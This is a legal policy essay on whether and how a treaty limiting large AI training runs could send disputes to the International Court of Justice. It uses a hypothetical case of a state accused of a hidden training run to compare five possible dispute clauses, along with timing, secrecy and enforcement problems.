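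A much stricter text accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Governments would have to tell a new International Superintelligence Agency in advance about training that uses more than 10²² operations. The drafters offer it as an illustration and acknowledge that they are not well versed in international law.

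Article XI of the draft superintelligence treaty sends disputes to the agency's Executive Council and does not mention a court. An accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complaining government can ask the Council to adjudicate and to approve a challenge inspection. Inspectors must then get access within 24 hours.

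The Council would have fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. It would decide most matters by majority, so no state would have a veto. However, nothing in the draft's articles stops a member from voting on a complaint against itself. If the Council found a violation, it could require extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

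Under Article XII, a party may take actions such as cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres if it has "credible evidence" that another state is trying to develop superintelligence, even if that state never joined the treaty. The party does not need the Council's approval, although the Council reviews the action afterwards.

The draft treats such strikes as self-defence under the UN Charter. The Court would probably disagree, because it required an armed attack in both the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms cases, and a training run is not an armed attack. Parties to the treaty would arguably have consented to the strikes in advance, but other states would not have. The draft does not exclude the Court's jurisdiction, so a state whose data centre was bombed could sue the attacker if both had made declarations covering the dispute.

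*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a more permissive treaty. Developers could train models using more than a certain amount of computation, but only with audits of the models, their security and the company's management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

A company that had spent billions on a model would want someone to review a pause order, and its government might too. A court could check whether the institutes had the power to give the order and had followed the agreed procedure. Checking their judgement of the risk would be much harder, because researchers consider the testing of AI models an immature science, as Scholefield and colleagues note.

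Other proposals draw on international criminal law, because only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce recommends studying the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide and other grave crimes. Under its principle of complementarity, the ICC acts only when national courts are unable or unwilling to. Pearce thinks an AI treaty could adopt this principle, along with the ICC's rules on cooperation between states. International oversight could also stop a company that broke the rules in one country from profiting in another. A footnote to the superintelligence draft suggests that governments consider making it a crime against humanity to deliberately try to develop superintelligence.

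Pearce concedes that governments are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court. The International Criminal Court cannot try companies, and the United States, China and Russia are not members. It would be more realistic to require each party to criminalize violations and to prosecute or extradite suspects. The nuclear terrorism convention imposes similar duties, and Russia, France and the United Kingdom have accepted compulsory settlement of disputes about them.

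### Where governments stand

In September 2026, leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. The statement does not mention a court, although twelve of the twenty countries accept the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction.

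The Paris Call of 9 November doesn't mention a court. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The companies promise mechanisms for shutting down their models, and the governments recognise a need for clear legal responsibility when large-scale harm crosses borders. The declaration contains no procedure for disputes. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

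On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists some proposed elements, including common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Guterres wants governments to develop the framework within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December.

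The US government rejected a global AI governance framework in June, IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. At talks in Shenzhen in November, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported. But supporting a UN body is very different from accepting a court's jurisdiction, which China has consistently refused to do in security disputes.

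The United States would first have to accept binding international limits on AI at all, so a court clause is not the current obstacle to a treaty.

### A hidden training run

Suppose Arcadia and Ruritania join a treaty banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Arcadia's intelligence service later concludes that a Ruritanian company is secretly training a model with ten times that many operations. Its evidence is satellite images of heat from three data centres, an intercepted telephone call and a source inside the company. Ruritania replies that the data centres are doing separate, smaller jobs, some of them for hospitals.

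The two governments disagree partly about facts, and someone has to establish what the chips are doing. They may also disagree about law if the treaty doesn't make clear when several connected jobs count as one training run, or whether further training of a finished model counts towards the limit. Scholefield and colleagues report that experts disagree about which computation a threshold should include. Judges could answer such questions, though careful drafters would try to settle them in the treaty.

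Ruritania's government may not have known about the run. The treaty could make a government responsible for any prohibited run on its territory, or only for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent one. If governments were responsible for every prohibited run, Arcadia would not have to prove what Ruritanian officials knew, as Bosnia had to with officials in Belgrade. But a government would then be in breach whenever a company evaded its controls, even if it had honestly tried to enforce them, and some governments might refuse to join on those terms.

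### Five possible clauses

The treaty could deal with the International Court of Justice in at least five ways.

| Option | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Silence | No article on disputes. |
| Express exclusion | The parties shall settle disputes about this treaty only through its own procedures. No party shall submit such a dispute to the International Court of Justice, even if both sides have accepted the Court's jurisdiction elsewhere. |
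| Consent in each dispute | The parties to a dispute may refer it to the International Court of Justice if all of them agree to do so in that case. |
| Compulsory jurisdiction with an opt-out | If the parties to a dispute have not settled it within 60 days of a request for talks, any of them may refer it to the International Court of Justice. A state may declare, when it joins this treaty, that it does not accept this article. |
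| Compulsory jurisdiction over narrow matters | Any party to a dispute may refer it to the International Court of Justice if it concerns the legal powers of the Agency, the immunities of its inspectors or the notice required for withdrawal. The Court shall not decide whether a prohibited training run took place. |

If the treaty said nothing about disputes, Arcadia could sue another country only if both had declarations accepting the court's jurisdiction over the case. Under present declarations, the United States and China, which lead the AI industry, could neither sue nor be sued. The same applies to France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the world's chip-making equipment, could sue each other. Britain, Canada and Germany would get six months' notice of a suit and could use that time to exclude disputes about AI.

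If the treaty expressly excluded the Court's jurisdiction, Arcadia could not bring its claim under it. The Court would probably enforce the exclusion, since most declarations accepting its jurisdiction exclude disputes that the parties have agreed to settle in another way. The wording has to be explicit, as Kenya learned when Somalia sued it.

The model wording covers only disputes about the treaty. If Arcadia bombed one of the data centres, Ruritania could still claim that the attack broke customary law, as Nicaragua did against the United States, provided both countries had suitable declarations. The drafters could exclude those claims too, but a country that feared its stronger neighbours would have good reason to object.

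The treaty could require both countries to consent before the court hears each dispute, which is essentially the Chemical Weapons Convention's solution. But Ruritania would have little reason to consent if it was hiding the run. The treaty should also say whether this clause overrides the two countries' declarations.

Under **compulsory jurisdiction with an opt-out**, Arcadia could sue unless either country had opted out. Many governments would probably remain bound, as they have under the convention against corruption. But the United States, China and India opted out of the equivalent clause in the nuclear terrorism convention and would probably do so again.

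The drafters would also have to decide who may sue. After The Gambia's case against Myanmar, any party might be able to sue unless the clause limited suits to injured states. That limit would work badly because a hidden training run may not have injured anyone yet. By the time it did, a lawsuit might be useless. The treaty could instead require several parties to support a suit, which would discourage weak claims without requiring an injury.

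Even with a compulsory clause, the *Monetary Gold* rule might block a case. If the Ruritanian company had rented chips in a third country, the judges might have to decide whether that country had broken the treaty before they could rule on Ruritania's conduct.

An AI agreement could give the Court compulsory jurisdiction over narrow matters. Arcadia could not ask the Court whether the run took place, but it could sue if Ruritania arrested an inspector as a spy or claimed to have left the treaty before its notice period ended. A dispute over withdrawal is a real possibility. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it claimed that it needed only one more day to leave, and the other parties never formally settled whether it had left. The superintelligence draft requires twelve months' notice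 and makes a departing state give up or disable its main AI hardware during that time, so the date of departure would matter a great deal.

A narrow clause could still affect the main accusation. The same draft lets the agency's director-general change the training limit immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days without the Council's approval. Suppose the director-general lowers the limit a week before the Ruritanian run, and the run exceeds only the new limit. Whether Ruritania broke the treaty then depends on whether the director-general had the power to change the limit. Judges could settle that question without finding out what happened inside the data centres.

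States have accepted something similar in civil aviation. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) decides disputes between states, and the losing side can appeal to the Court or to arbitrators. After Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft in 2017, Qatar complained to the ICAO council. The four governments argued that the real dispute was about terrorism and other matters outside aviation. In 2020 the Court held that the council could hear the complaint. The appeal took two years and settled only the question of the council's jurisdiction, but it shows that states will let judges supervise a technical body even when its work touches on security.

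### How long a ruling would take

The Gambia's case against Myanmar took seven years. The superintelligence draft defines its standard unit of computing power as one Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. If the Ruritanian company had 10,000 such chips and used 40 percent of their capacity, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take

10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

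With 100,000 chips, the run would take about three days. The Court took almost three weeks to order Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, so an interim order might come in time to stop the slower run but not the three-day run. The draft's own procedure could put inspectors in the building in about a week if the Council voted quickly, which would also be too late for the three-day run.

The rules could also change during a long case. Two researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues think governments should revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. At that rate, a threshold could change about forty times during a seven-year case. The judges would apply the limit in force on the day of the run, so their ruling would still be valid, but it would do little to clarify the limits that mattered by then.

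A late judgment could still determine whether Ruritania owed compensation, or whether Arcadia had broken the law by attacking a data centre. It could also guide other parties if the same legal question came up again.

### What both sides would keep secret

Arcadia would want to protect its source and its telephone tap, but Ruritania would have secrets too. Computer logs that could clear Ruritania might also reveal the company's training methods, its customers' data or military work done on the same chips. Because Arcadia would receive copies, Ruritania might have to give a rival valuable technical information to prove its innocence. The company would not be a party to the case and would depend on its government to protect its trade secrets.

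Inspectors could solve part of this problem. Arcadia could tell the agency where to look, and inspectors could examine the logs in the data centre and report only what they found about the training run. The superintelligence draft would require them to give the Council only information relevant to the treaty. If the dispute later reached the Court, the judges could rely on the inspectors' report, as they relied on UN investigators in the Myanmar case.

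Ruritania might object that it could not test the inspectors' conclusions without the full file. A more serious problem is that the company could delete its logs and copy the finished model to another country before anyone arrived. An interim order to preserve evidence would help, as would a treaty rule letting the Council presume a violation if a company destroyed its records after an accusation.

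### What Ruritania could do if it lost

Suppose the Court ordered Ruritania to have the model deleted. Ruritania could delete one copy and keep another, and inspectors might never find it, because a model is a set of files that fits on ordinary disks. It would be easier to monitor the chips the company would need to run the model widely than to prove that no copy existed.

If Ruritania refused to obey, Arcadia could go to the Security Council, where Ruritania or an ally might have a veto. The draft's Executive Council would be more powerful than the Court in this respect, since a majority of its members could vote to call for sanctions or the surrender of hardware. Ruritania could also announce its withdrawal from the treaty, but under the draft it would have to cooperate for twelve months and would remain exposed to protective actions after it left.

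These powers also create a need for an impartial decision. If the Council wrongly found that a hidden run had taken place, Ruritania could lose much of its computing industry or come under attack. A government might therefore be more willing to let judges review the Council's decisions than to let Arcadia sue it directly.

### Advisory opinions

The treaty could also let the agency ask the Court for an advisory opinion. A clause might read, "The Executive Council may, with the authorisation of the UN General Assembly, request an advisory opinion on any legal question within the scope of the Agency's activities."

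The UN Charter allows the General Assembly to authorise only UN organs and specialised agencies to request advisory opinions from the Court, so a new AI agency would need a formal relationship with the United Nations. The best precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the Assembly authorised to request opinions in 1957 even though it is not strictly a specialised agency.

A new authorisation would probably need only a simple majority, but it might be controversial. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance on 25 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. With the same support, an authorisation would pass if it needed a simple majority but fail if the Assembly decided to require two thirds.

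In Ruritania's case, the Executive Council could ask the Court whether connected jobs in separate data centres count as one training run. The treaty could make the answer binding on Ruritania. The Court took between seven and twenty months to give its main opinions on nuclear weapons, occupation and disputed territory. At that pace, an opinion would come too late to stop a training run, but it could still clarify a rule that the agency will apply for years.

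Even without this clause, the General Assembly could ask the Court its own question about AI.

### How the three positions would choose

Governments that want to keep vital interests out of court would probably expressly exclude the court's jurisdiction. If advanced AI could determine who wins a war, they would not let judges order them to stop developing it. The argument for exclusion is less convincing if one country's AI could endanger all the others, because that country's demand to judge its own conduct then conflicts with the survival of the others. Dill's concern about escalation also applies to protective actions. A state that bombed a data centre because it had misread a satellite image could start a war, which is a strong reason not to let the attacker alone decide whether the strike was justified.

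Those who worry about sovereignty costs would choose different arrangements for different treaties. A bilateral agreement between the United States and China would probably have a private commission and no court. Impartial findings would be useful to more governments in a treaty with many parties, so compulsory jurisdiction over narrow matters would be easier to justify.

Civilian uses of AI strengthen the case for some compulsory procedure. An agency that monitored chips and approved large training runs would make many routine decisions affecting hospitals, carmakers and ordinary software companies. If it wrongly delayed a sale of chips, a company would lose money, but no country's survival would be at risk. Compensation could repair much of the harm, and Guzman's model most favours a binding procedure in such cases. Arbitrators with technical training could decide these cases faster than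 the International Court of Justice, and companies could take part directly if the treaty allowed it.

Supporters of the Court would prefer compulsory jurisdiction with an opt-out, but they would have to accept that the United States and China, if they joined, would probably use it. The clause could still be useful if countries such as Japan and the Netherlands remained bound. The Court could then decide, for example, whether the Netherlands had broken the treaty by exporting a machine needed to make AI chips, though a judgment could not make Washington or Beijing stop a training run.
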